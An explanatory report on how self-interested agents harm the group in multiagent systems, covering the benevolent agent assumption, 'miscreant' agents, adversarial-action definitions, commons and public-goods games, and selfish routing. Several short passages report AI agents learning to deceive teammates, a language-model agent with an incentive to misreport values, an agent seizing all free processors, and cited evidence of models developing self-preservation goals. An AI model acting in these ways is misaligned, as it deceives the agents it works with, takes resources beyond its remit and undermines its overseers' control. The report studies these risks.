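# How self-interested agents come to harm the group in multiagent systems

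## What a miscreant agent is, and the assumption it breaks

A multiagent system is a set of artificial agents that act in a shared environment, such as warehouse robots in the same aisles or trading programs in one online market. Engineers have designed many of these systems as if every agent wanted the same thing. But agents that pursue their own interests can damage other agents or the whole system, even without intending to. Some researchers call such agents miscreants. The subject lies between computer science and economics because the agents are programs and the harm they do follows from their incentives.

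### Basic terms

An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings, decides and acts. For example, a warehouse robot is an agent if it detects a blocked aisle and takes another. An agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The warehouse robot might lose one point of utility for every minute of delay.

The textbook example of Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, covers most of the other terms. Two people share a network. TCP, the protocol that governs their traffic, makes a sender slow down when the network is congested. Each user can run a correct version of TCP, which slows down, or a defective version, which does not. The delays in milliseconds, with a minus sign so that higher is better, give these utilities (the first user's comes first):

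| | Second user: correct | Second user: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **First user: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **First user: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities. Here it is −2 if both users run the correct version, −4 if only one does and −6 if neither does. A user who switches to the defective version saves 1 ms whatever the other user does, and adds 3 ms to the other's delay. Those 3 ms are an externality, an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent does not count in its own utility. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both users to run the defective version, since a user who switched back alone would wait 4 ms instead of 3.

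Adding up utilities is meaningful only if they share a common unit. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that a utility function still describes the same preferences after it is multiplied by any positive constant. If the first user's numbers are multiplied by ten, the sum for "both correct" becomes −11 and the sum for "first user defective, second correct" becomes −4, so the outcome that was worse for the pair now looks better. Utilities measured in milliseconds or money do have a common unit, so their sum is meaningful. Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, doubt that a single measure of the group's good exists when the participants cannot agree whose goal matters more. Social welfare is the measure of the group's interest here unless another is stated.

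Systems also differ in who may take part. Whitsel's doctoral dissertation, *Context-Based Approach to Detecting Miscreant Agent Behavior in Open Multiagent Systems* (2013), describes a closed system as a stable society of agents, usually under one administrator. One company's robot fleet is an example. An open multiagent system lets agents come and go, and no single party controls them all, as in a public auction that anyone's bidding program may join.

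### The benevolent agent assumption

Research on groups of artificial agents began as distributed artificial intelligence. Its typical problem was too large or too spread out for one machine. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992) surveys the methods, two of which show what the field took for granted. In task sharing, an agent passes on a task it cannot do. In the best-known scheme, the Contract Net, the agent announces the task, collects bids from others and awards it to the most suitable bidder. In result sharing, agents exchange partial solutions until they reach a complete one. This suits problems such as monitoring national air traffic, where each agent sees only a small part.

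Contracting and result sharing both depend on willing helpers. As Durfee observed, contracting generally assumes that an agent will gladly take a task if it can do it and has no other commitment. Agents that share results give away information and expect nothing in return.

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this design habit the benevolent agent assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, and set it aside. They wrote that virtually all researchers in the field had assumed agents with identical or non-conflicting goals, which would therefore trade data and carry out whatever tasks others requested. One of their examples was an automated secretary that has to agree on a meeting time with another secretary while representing its owner's wishes. Another was a pair of autonomous military vehicles from two allied armies, which are on the same side but have different objectives. In both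 examples, the parties' interests overlap only in part, and methods built for complete agreement could not handle the differences.

Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced it with a model of bargaining. Each agent submits the set of joint outcomes it would accept. If some outcomes appear in every agent's set, a fair arbiter picks one of them and all the agents must carry it out. They applied this model to the prisoner's dilemma, the general form of the TCP game above, and proved that the agents cooperate if they all know that they reason about offers in the same way. An agent loses nothing by offering the outcome it likes best, in which it defects and the other cooperates, but it knows that a rational partner will not offer that outcome. Adding mutual cooperation to its offer therefore cannot hurt it. The partner reasons likewise, so mutual cooperation is the one outcome in both offers.

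This result depends on the agents being bound to carry out the deal. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that if the two TCP users can only talk beforehand, both still choose the defective version. So the 1985 model drops the assumption of benevolence but requires some way to make promises binding, which an open system with no authority over its members may lack.

The older literature can be confusing because it uses "benevolent" in two senses. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, sorted the definitions into two groups. For Rosenschein and Genesereth, benevolent agents have common or non-conflicting goals. For Jennings, Wooldridge, Luck, d'Inverno and others, a benevolent agent accepts every request for help. *Other Attributes of Agency* combines the two senses in one sentence, stating that the agents have no conflicting goals and that each will therefore always try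 to do what another asks.

The "therefore" does not always hold, because agents that share a goal may still refuse one another's requests. Durfee gives the case of specialists in marketing, design and manufacture who all want to produce a good, profitable car but disagree about how, because each interprets the goal through different knowledge and preferences. Conversely, a program that grants every request will help even a competitor whose goals oppose its own. Mohamed and Huhns also report a 1987 objection by Durfee and others that agents with a common goal are really selfish, since they act only to advance their own interpretation of it. Mohamed and Huhns themselves define benevolence as voluntary help that brings no immediate reward and does not keep the helper from its goal. They model it with cars on a road where a mattress has fallen. Moving the mattress takes a car 10 clock cycles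 by default and driving round it takes 5, so a benevolent driver spends 5 extra cycles to help the cars behind. From here on, "the benevolent agent assumption" means the one Rosenschein and Genesereth named, that agents have common or non-conflicting goals and so help one another freely.

Durfee records a dispute about whether designers can simply make the assumption true. Some researchers held that nobody can instil common goals in autonomous agents, and that cooperation has to grow out of selfishness. Others replied that the agents are artificial, so their builders can give them any goals they like. The reply is sound for a closed system with a single builder. In an open system it fails because of users' interests, as Rasmusson and Janson explained. People who write their own agents will write agents that serve them. People who choose among ready-made agents will avoid those that harm them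 to benefit someone else. If no others are available, people will use these only for tasks where having no agent would be worse.

In their example, a hotel is full, and a stranger tells a guest's booking agent that he wants the room more than the guest does. An agent built for cooperative resource allocation gives up the room. Rasmusson and Janson concluded that unselfish agents make an open system exploitable rather than efficient. They were arguing about what people would build. There was little to observe in 1999, and they themselves complained that the agents in most electronic markets had no true self-interest and played fixed strategies towards a common goal.

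The assumption has persisted well outside the field where it was named. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that earlier multi-agent systems in machine learning assumed aligned objectives, yet its own loose definition of a multiagent system still includes "a shared goal". Guidance for organisations that deploy agents has begun to drop the assumption. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation whose agent meets an unfamiliar agent in an open environment cannot assume that the other agent's incentives align with its own, know whom that agent acts for, or even be sure that it is an AI.

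### The miscreant agent

The term "miscreant agent" comes from Larry Whitsel and Roy Turner, computer scientists at the University of Maine system. In *A Context-Based Approach to Detecting Miscreant Behavior and Collusion* (2011), they observed that most multiagent systems assume either cooperation or complete self-interest, whereas they were interested in systems that mix the two. In *Using Contextual Knowledge for Trust Strategy Selection* (2015), they call an agent a miscreant if it is likely to act against the interests of the agent observing it, the society of agents, or both. They went on to build a trust system that changes its strategy when it detects such agents.

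In Whitsel's dissertation, an agent may be a miscreant because its designer had malicious intent or because its self-interest fits badly with the system in which it acts. *Dealing with "Miscreant Agents"*, which describes the project at the university's MaineSAIL laboratory, applies the word even to an agent with "no overt goal" of hurting the system. Here, "miscreant" means an agent that works against other agents or the group through self-interest, unless malice is mentioned.

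In Whitsel and Turner's example, one bidder in a series of auctions with open, ascending bids always bids aggressively and never wins. This makes no sense for the bidder alone, who bears the cost of taking part and risks having to buy, but it raises the price the seller receives. An observer that looks at who benefits can infer that the two are colluding (coordinating for their own benefit at others' expense), even if it has seen no messages between them. Nothing in the example suggests that they want to hurt buyers. The seller has a reason to collude because the auction pays sellers more when prices rise.

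Whitsel's definition depends on a point of view, since it judges an agent's behaviour undesirable relative to the goals of the agent observing it. A buyer that outbids a rival for a good it values more harms the rival but not the group. To avoid counting ordinary competition as misconduct, the sections below look for losses in social welfare, or in another stated measure of the group's interest, rather than losses to a competitor. The term "miscreant" is little used outside the Maine group, and the same behaviour appears in the literature under other names. *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996) simulates agents with "parasite" and "selfish" attitudes and refers to exploiters. *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Winoto and Tang, 2008) describes agents that maximise their utility through illegal actions as malicious, though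 "self-interested" would fit their motive better.

### A formal classification and its gap

In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička tried to replace this loose vocabulary with definitions, starting from studies of war and crime. Wars are wasteful because the parties could have negotiated the same settlement without the losses of fighting, and the economics of crime deals with acts that harm society more than they benefit the criminal. On this view, agents behave adversarially when their actions impose a net loss on the group.

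The game has a single round. Each agent A picks an action, and the actions together determine an outcome, which gives A a utility u_A. The sum of all agents' utilities is u. Rehák and colleagues define four kinds of action, always holding the other agents' actions fixed.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose an agent has two options. The first gives it +10 and the other agents −15 in total. The second gives everyone 0.

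| Kind of action | Condition | The +10/−15 action |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | It gives the highest social welfare | No: welfare is −5, against 0 for the alternative |
| Competitive | It gives the highest utility to its agent among actions that do not lower welfare | No: it lowers welfare |
| Self-interested | It gives the highest utility to its agent among all actions | Yes: 10 against 0 |
| Adversarial | Some alternative gives much higher welfare and would cost the agent little or nothing | No: the alternative would cost the agent 10 |

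In symbols, an action *a* is adversarial if the agent has another action *b* such that u(*a*) ≪ u(*b*) and u_A(*a*) ≲ u_A(*b*), where ≪ means "much less than" and ≲ means "less than or about equal to". The action here leaves the group worse off, but it is not adversarial. Even if a drop in welfare from 0 to −5 is large enough to meet the first condition, the second fails because the agent's own utility of 10 is not less than or about equal to 0.

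Rehák and colleagues chose this deliberately. They did not want to require an agent to sacrifice a significant part of its own utility to spare the others, and they refused to call an action adversarial if the agent had no alternative. This is a reasonable standard of blame, but it works less well as an account of harm. It is also narrower than the ideas behind it, since a thief who gains 10 and whose victims lose 15 is a textbook case in the economics of crime.

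The gap matters because the paper later claims that a decrease in social welfare implies adversarial behaviour somewhere in the community. The proof considers "only types of actions" that are cooperative, competitive or adversarial. Since cooperative and competitive actions cannot lower welfare, it attributes any fall to an adversarial action. But the proof leaves out self-interested actions, and the claim is false once they are included, because the +10/−15 action is self-interested and lowers welfare by 5. Rehák and colleagues come close to saying so a little earlier, when they remark that total utility may fall in many real cases even though each agent optimises locally.

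A designer who relied on the claim would watch for agents that do great damage for little gain and miss those that gain a lot from the damage they do, which have a stronger incentive to do it.

The classification is still useful for the cases it covers. An action is rationally adversarial if it is both adversarial and self-interested. If the agent's gain in the example were 1 instead of 10, the action would qualify, provided that 1 counts as small. If the agent lost 1 by harming the others, the action would be irrationally adversarial. The definitions set no threshold for a small gain, and this matters in the TCP game. Switching to the defective version reduces the user's delay by 1 ms but increases the pair's total delay by 2 ms, and whether that is adversarial depends on how much a millisecond is worth.

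An action's class can also depend on the time horizon. Rehák and colleagues count expected future profits as part of utility, including the effect of future partners' attitudes. If the agent in the example expects to lose 9 of its 10 points to retaliation, its gain is only 1 and the exemption for large gains no longer applies. Side payments can also make restraint better for everyone. If the other agents give the agent 12 points to refrain from the harmful action, it receives 12 instead of 10 and they lose 12 instead of 15. This bargain is possible only if agents can transfer utility to one another.

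An adversarial action is intentional if the agent knows of the better alternative, and otherwise unintentional. Limited computing power, private information, noise and a lack of shared conventions can cause unintentional adversarial actions. Rehák and colleagues warn that the agents may then disagree about what caused the common loss. Conversely, an agent that gives up a comfortable position to bring the system to a better state may look adversarial to others that don't see the long-term benefit.

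### Where a program gets an interest of its own

A program does not want money or rest, so its self-interest must have another source. The most obvious is its owner. Rasmusson and Janson's travel agent, for example, should negotiate a good price for its client, not maximise the airlines' profit. The agent's utility represents a person's preferences, so a conflict between two such agents is a conflict between their owners, carried out at software speed.

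Private interests can also arise among agents with a single owner. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagined robots that build a space station. The robots share one purpose, but each has its own task, and the tasks conflict when fuel runs low. If the engineer scores each robot only on its own part of the work, the robot will maximise that score without considering whether its neighbours have fuel.

Other agents acquire their interests in training. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward, and whatever the reward measures becomes its utility in practice. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) isolates the effect of the reward by first training a team to cooperate, then replacing one member with an agent that learns to maximise only its own return while the rest of the team stays unchanged. The researchers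 expected that if the agents competed for rewards from a finite pool, the new agent would learn to send false information without being programmed to deceive.

A language-model agent is one whose decisions a large language model makes, and a few sentences in its prompt (its written instructions) can give it an incentive, as a reward would. The designer uses the prompt to assign the agent a role, and the role gives it something to gain or lose. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent learns the true values of certain cells on a grid and reports them to a partner. The partner chooses cells based on this report, and the first agent chooses from what is left. The first agent therefore has a reason to misstate the values if it wants the valuable cells, so the researchers measured the share of reported values that differed from the truth,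 over four rounds in each of eight trials.

An agent may harm the group just by pursuing its assigned task, even without a rival. An agent told to finish a computation as fast as possible, if it takes the instruction literally, has reason to seize every free processor, including those that other users are about to need. Its owner might have objected if asked. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* treats such cases as examples of an old problem in economics. A principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal does not, and checking the agent's work is costly, so the agent may not act in the principal's best interest. The paper also cites evidence that language models develop goals nobody assigned, such as self-preservation, but the agent in the computation example could cause harm without any such goals.

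### Self-interest, malice and fault

"Self-interested" has a wide and a narrow meaning. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their game theory course slides *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, use the wide one, which requires only that an agent has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on it. An agent devoted to charity would qualify. From here on, this report uses the narrow meaning in the table above, in which an agent picks the action that is best for its own utility and gives no weight to the utility of others.

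Self-interested and malicious agents differ in the weight they give to others' payoffs. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by its own payoff plus *w* times the payoff of everyone else. A self-interested agent has *w* = 0, an agent with *w* = 1 maximises social welfare, and a malicious agent, for which harm to others is itself an aim, has a negative *w*. Economists similarly describe altruism as a preference under which benefits to others raise one's own utility, and spite as one under which they may lower it, as CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains.

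For the +10/−15 action the total is 10 − 15*w*, which beats the alternative's 0 whenever *w* is below two thirds. A self-interested agent therefore takes the action, as does a malicious one, and so does an agent that cares about the others half as much as about itself. This makes a single harmful act weak evidence of motive. An act that lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and the others' by 15 is stronger evidence, because a self-interested agent declines it, while an agent with *w* = −1 scores it at +13 and takes it. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) use a related model, in which agents weigh their own welfare against that of others, and find that they can reliably tell an agent's own rewards from its altruism if they place the agent in varied groups.

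A faulty agent is different again, because its harmful behaviour need not serve any goal. In the TCP example, a sender that fails to slow down may have a bug that its owner would gladly fix, or its owner may have installed the defective version to save a millisecond. The other user suffers the same delay either way, and nobody can tell from the packets alone which it is. Fixing the bug ends the harm in the first case, but an owner who chose the defective version will keep it until the payoffs change.

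## Theory: how private gain becomes group loss

In the TCP game, a user who switches to the defective version reduces their own delay by one millisecond but increases the pair's total delay by two. Computer scientists and economists have described several other situations in which one agent's gain harms the group. They specify every payoff in advance, so anyone can check who gains, who loses and by how much.

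### The local improvement assumption

Many designers assume that if one or more agents improve their own performance while the performance of all other agents stays the same, the performance of the system improves. In *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, Jensen and Lesser (2002) call this the local improvement assumption. They use the term "social pathology" for cases where agents interact in such a way that local improvements do not improve the system.

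If a system's performance is the sum of its agents' performance, the assumption holds as long as the other agents' performance stays the same. In practice, designers tend to forget this condition and expect any local improvement to help, although one agent's improvement often lowers the performance of others. Jensen and Lesser's agents are adaptive, meaning they change their own behaviour to raise a local score, so the problem can also arise among agents with a single owner, like the space-station robots.

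The best known of the four pathologies they describe is the tragedy of the commons, in which an agent uses more of a shared resource and so reduces its value to everyone else. The standard illustration, from Hardin's 1968 paper, is a pasture that several herdsmen overgraze. Jensen and Lesser's computing example is a processor with a capacity of 100 units, shared by ten agents that each need 8 units for useful work. Switching between programs uses 2 units per agent, which leaves exactly the 80 units they need. When an eleventh agent joins, the overhead rises to 22 units and useful work falls to 78.

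If the processor divides the useful work equally, each agent gets 78/11, or about 7.1 units. The newcomer gains 7.1 units by joining, while the other ten drop from 8 to 7.1 each and lose about 9.1 between them. The difference of 2 is the extra overhead.

A twelfth agent faces the same choice. With *m* agents on a full processor, each gets 100/*m* − 2 units, which stays above zero until *m* reaches 50. If the agents have no better use for their time, they will keep joining until 49 of them share 2 units of useful work.

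The loss in the example comes from the lack of spare capacity and the overhead of switching. While the processor has spare capacity, a ninth or tenth agent adds 8 units of useful work and takes nothing from the others. If switching were free, an agent that joined a full processor would take from the others exactly what it gained, leaving the total unchanged. Jensen and Lesser mention prices as a common solution. A charge of 9.1 units, equal to the harm done to the others, would keep out a newcomer that stands to gain only 7.1, but whoever sets the charge needs honest information about what the agents need.

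The processor recovers as soon as the extra agents leave, but a resource that has to regrow may not. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a game with such a resource. With four agents, the stock starts at 16 units, and in each round an agent takes either an eighth of it or a quarter. If all four take an eighth, they get 2 units each and the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If one agent takes a quarter once, it gets 4 units, only 6 remain, and the stock regrows to 13.5. Even if everyone takes an eighth from then on, each agent loses about 0.7 units to smaller harvests while the stock recovers. Overall, the agent that took more gains 1.3 units, and the other three together lose 2.1. If all four take a quarter in the first round, nothing is left to regrow and every later harvest is zero.

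In lock-in, agents do better by conforming to one another, but the group loses something that no agent's own score includes. Jensen and Lesser give the example of diversity among operating systems. Each owner gains by choosing the popular system, which has more software and more people who can help, but once every machine runs it, a virus that exploits a single flaw can reach them all.

Conformity can also hold a group to an inferior standard. Suppose ten agents each choose between an old and a new message format. An agent earns 1 point for each other agent it matches on the old format, or 2 points for each it matches on the new one. When all use the old format, each earns 9 points. An agent that switches alone earns nothing, so nobody switches, although each would earn 18 if all did. Unlike the eleventh user of the processor, no agent here profits at the others' expense. Each is waiting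 for others to switch, and once four have switched, the rest gain by switching too.

Cycling is a series of reactions that returns the agents to where they began, or that never ends. Jensen and Lesser's main example is an arms race between states. A computing equivalent would be two programs that compete for appointments on a booking site, each checking the site once a second. If one doubles its rate, it wins two thirds of the appointments instead of half. The other then doubles its rate too, so each wins half again, but the site now handles four requests a second instead of two. In an old network fault, messages travelled round a ring of routers for ever, but Jensen and Lesser distinguish this from cycling because the routers' own behaviour never changed.

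Blocking occurs when a role has room for only a few agents and those who hold it keep out others who would do more for the group. For example, a laboratory with one graphics processor might let a program keep it until the program's job ends. A job worth 3 to its owner could then hold up a job worth 10. The first program would lose 3 by leaving and gain nothing, so it stays. If the owners could trade, a payment of 5 from the second owner to the first would leave both better off.

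Jensen and Lesser saw no obvious way to guarantee the local improvement assumption without giving up the benefits of multiagent systems. Designers could make the agents fully independent, but then the agents could not help each other.

### The public goods game

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. The standard model is the public goods game, in which each of *n* agents has one unit to contribute or keep. The game multiplies the contributions by *k* and divides the result equally among all *n* agents, including those that kept their unit. If *c* agents contribute, each contributor ends with *ck*/*n* and each of the others ends with *ck*/*n* + 1.

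An agent that contributes 1 therefore gets back *k*/*n* from its own contribution. With four agents and a multiplier of 2, it gets back 0.5, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, an agent gets 0.5 more by withholding, so a self-interested agent withholds whatever it expects the others to do. If all four withhold, each ends with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had if all had contributed. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. Social welfare is *n* + *c*(*k* − 1), so every withheld contribution lowers it by *k* − 1. The dilemma exists when *k* is more than 1, so that contributions help the group, and less than *n*, so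 that a contributor gets back less than it puts in.

Willis and colleagues describe the same conflict in computing. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that limits how many requests it will answer. An assistant that sends requests aggressively serves its own user better, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone.

Enlarging the group while *k* stays at 2 makes contributing less attractive. The contributor's own return falls from 0.5 with four agents to 0.125 with 16 and to less than 0.01 with 256, so an agent in the largest group gains almost a full unit by withholding. The harm also becomes harder to notice, because one withheld contribution lowers the other 255 agents' combined payoff by nearly 2 units but each agent's payoff by less than 0.01.

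Whether a contributor's return falls as the group grows depends on how the benefit is divided. Processor time used by one agent is unavailable to the others, so a larger group leaves less for each. But a published software fix helps every agent that installs it, however many there are. For goods like this, *k* grows with *n*, so the contributor's return need not fall.

### Selfish routing and the price of anarchy

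In traffic models, the price of anarchy measures the loss from self-interest. It is the ratio of the total travel time at equilibrium to the lowest total travel time that any arrangement could achieve, which allows comparison between systems. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest causes the group no loss.

The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, no driver gains by leaving it, and at equilibrium all of them are on it and take an hour. If half of them used the wide road, those drivers would still take an hour, but the rest would take half an hour. The average would be 3/4 of an hour, which is the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

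The better arrangement makes no driver worse off, but it does not last, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by switching. A driver who switches considers the delay *x* on the narrow road but ignores the delay added to everyone already there, which also totals *x*. Drivers who counted both would compare 2*x* with the wide road's delay of 1 and split evenly between the roads. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, explain road traffic in general the same way, saying that users do not pay for their external costs.

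Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, is a case where a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either town A or town B. The roads from the start to A and from B to the end each take *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers on that road. The other two roads always take 45 minutes each. At equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

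Now the authorities build a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it travels from the start through A and B to the end in about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 drivers on them, the congestible roads take 40 minutes each, compared with 45 for each of the other roads, so the new route is the best choice whatever other drivers do. Everyone takes it, and every journey now lasts 80 minutes. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* calculates that a driver who went back to an old route would need 85. A planner could bring the average down to 64.7 minutes by sending only 500 drivers over the link. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) stresses that the paradox occurs only where users choose their routes independently and do not cooperate.

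Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved a limit on such losses. The price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if the delay on every road is linear, meaning it has the form *ax* + *b* with *a* and *b* nonnegative. Pigou's two roads reach this limit. The bound holds for networks of any size and shape, with any number of origins and destinations, but it assumes that each agent controls a negligible share of the traffic, knows the delays exactly and takes the quickest route available, and that the traffic has settled into equilibrium.

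To show that the best possible traffic pattern cannot have much less total delay than the equilibrium, the proof builds that pattern in two steps. The first step halves the equilibrium traffic on every route. With linear delays, this is the best way to route half the traffic, and its total delay is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. The second step adds the other half in the best way possible. If a road carries *x* units at equilibrium, each with delay *ax* + *b*, then an extra unit at half that load raises the road's total delay by 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b* = *ax* + *b*, the same as the delay of a single unit at equilibrium. The second step therefore adds at least half of the equilibrium total. Any way of routing all the traffic has a total delay of at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the equilibrium total.

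The limit disappears when delays can rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, all drivers still use it at equilibrium and take an hour. Sending about a fifth of them down the wide road would remove most of the delay on the narrow road and reduce the average to 0.28 hours. The equilibrium average is therefore 3.5 times the best possible one, and higher powers raise this ratio without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, even in these cases, the total travel time of selfish traffic never exceeds that of the best routing of twice as much traffic. An operator who cannot control routes can therefore make up for some of the loss by adding capacity.

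Multiagent systems often have a few large agents instead of countless small ones. The guarantee about doubled traffic still holds if each agent can split its load over several routes, but it fails if each must send its whole load along one route. Roughgarden and Tardos give a two-agent example in which the equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best outcome. With linear delays and equal, indivisible loads, the worst ratio is 2.5 instead of 4/3.

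### Cooperation through repeated play

The main reply to these results is that agents often meet again. A self-interested agent may contribute in one round because it would otherwise lose the others' cooperation in the next. How much that future loss matters to the agent depends on its discount factor, *δ*, which is the value it puts on a unit of payoff in the next round relative to a unit now. A low *δ* can reflect impatience or a good chance that there will be no next round.

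Take the public goods game with four agents and a multiplier of 2, repeated without a fixed end. Suppose each agent contributes until someone withholds, and then everyone withholds for ever. An agent that keeps contributing receives 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in all. An agent that withholds receives 2.5 once and 1 in each later round, worth 2.5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Contributing is at least as good when

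2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2.5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible, since an agent that expects the others to withhold does best to withhold as well.

For other values the condition is *δ* ≥ (*n* − *k*)/(*k*(*n* − 1)). With *k* = 2, the minimum *δ* rises from 1/3 for four agents to just under 1/2 for very large groups, so size alone seems to be a minor obstacle. But meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible, because universal withholding remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, and each agent has to guess which equilibrium the others will follow. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran experiments in which the required discount factor stayed the same as groups grew. Cooperation still fell with group size, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

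The argument also needs an open-ended future. If all the agents know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to contribute in it. Because everyone will withhold in the last round regardless, the threat of retaliation cannot deter withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) confirms that defection throughout is the only equilibrium in this case, but shows that expelling defectors can sustain cooperation even with a fixed number of rounds. Expulsion requires the group to know who defected.

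Anonymous players lack that knowledge. In the games of Willis and colleagues, each player sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Permanent retaliation can still work, because a total of three contributions out of four is enough to trigger it, but it punishes the three contributors along with the defector. If the others notice a withheld contribution only with probability *q*, the condition for the four-agent game becomes *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*). An agent that expects to go unnoticed nine times out of ten will contribute only if its discount factor is at least 5/6. However, Duffy and Xie (2016) cite a proof by Kandori that, under certain conditions on the game, a norm of cooperation can survive even among anonymous players who meet new partners at random.

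Recording errors make cooperation harder to sustain in large groups. Suppose each contribution has a 1% chance of going missing from the record, even though the group receives its benefit. With four agents, permanent retaliation starts by accident after about 25 rounds on average. With *n* agents, the chance of a clean record in any round is 0.99 to the power *n*. Even if everyone contributes, cooperation continues to the next round only with that probability, so the discount factor multiplied by it must now meet the old threshold. In groups of more than 70 agents, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. A more forgiving rule, such as ignoring one or two missing contributions, makes accidental retaliation less likely, but it also lets an agent withhold occasionally and have this mistaken for a recording error.

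Free entry weakens cooperation by letting agents avoid retaliation. An agent that withholds gains 0.5, and if it can then join another cooperating group under a new name, it can collect the same gain again. To deter this, taking a new identity must reduce the agent's payoff by at least 0.5/*δ*, or about 0.56 units for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a large degree of cooperation can still emerge if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Honest newcomers are also treated poorly, which Friedman and Resnick describe as an inherent social cost.

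*The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a similar result for populations in which successful strategies spread. It finds that agents who keep changing identity can undermine Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, unless new identities are expensive enough. Agents that discriminate by reputation can withstand them, but only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which again lowers social welfare. An experiment with human subjects by the economist Kenju Kamei fits the theory. When subjects could hide their identity for free, a sizeable share did, and the communities failed to cooperate. When they had to pay to hide it, almost everyone disclosed their identity and cooperation succeeded.

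### Where private and group gain coincide

Self-interest does no harm in some versions of these games. If the multiplier in the public goods game exceeds the number of agents, agents get back more than they contribute. With four agents and a multiplier of 5, each unit contributed returns 1.25 units to the contributor. Jensen and Lesser call actions that improve both local and system performance the "blessing of the commons". Their example is a blackboard system, in which agents post their findings to a shared store that all can use.

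Selfish routing can also be harmless. Roughgarden and Tardos note that it is optimal when the delay on every road is proportional to its load. Suppose two roads take *x* and 2*x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers on that road. Two thirds of the drivers choose the first road, every journey takes two thirds of an hour, and no planner could lower the average. The drivers still ignore the delay they cause others, but that delay is in the same proportion to their own on every road, so ignoring it doesn't distort their choice.

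A threshold can align some agents' interests with the group's. Willis and colleagues use a game in which a disaster strikes unless enough agents pay for prevention. Suppose two of four agents must pay 1 unit each, and everyone then receives 2. If exactly one other agent pays, a self-interested agent pays as well, because it gives up 1 unit and receives 2. Having exactly two agents pay is therefore an equilibrium, and it is also the best outcome for the group. But universal refusal is an equilibrium too, because an agent that pays alone loses its unit without preventing the disaster.

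### What the proofs assume about agents

The proofs show that agents can harm the group without malice. Roughgarden and Tardos assume users who are "purely selfish (but not malicious)", and no agent in these models gains from another's delay or smaller harvest.

Real agents may not always meet the theory's premises. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) consider exact equilibrium "often too restrictive" as a model of drivers, who may misjudge travel times or prefer a familiar route. They let drivers accept any route up to a fraction *ε* slower than the quickest. When delays grow linearly with traffic, total travel time can rise or fall by roughly the square root of *ε*, so a tolerance of 1% can change it by about 10%.

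One example puts ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. Fully selfish drivers take the narrow road every time and need 10 hours. If each driver takes the wide road once, with a tenth of them doing so at each stage, the journey takes 9.1 hours, although a driver who always took the narrow road would need only 9. By accepting a slightly slower route, drivers all save 9% of their travel time. In other networks, an equally slight departure from the quickest route increases total travel time, so the loss predicted for fully self-interested agents may not be close to the loss that nearly self-interested agents produce.

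Agents also have to reach the equilibrium. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) states that agents in routing games do reach it if they take turns switching to their best route, and it tests whether language-model agents settle there. Agents that all switch at once, or that act on old information, are not guaranteed to reach it.

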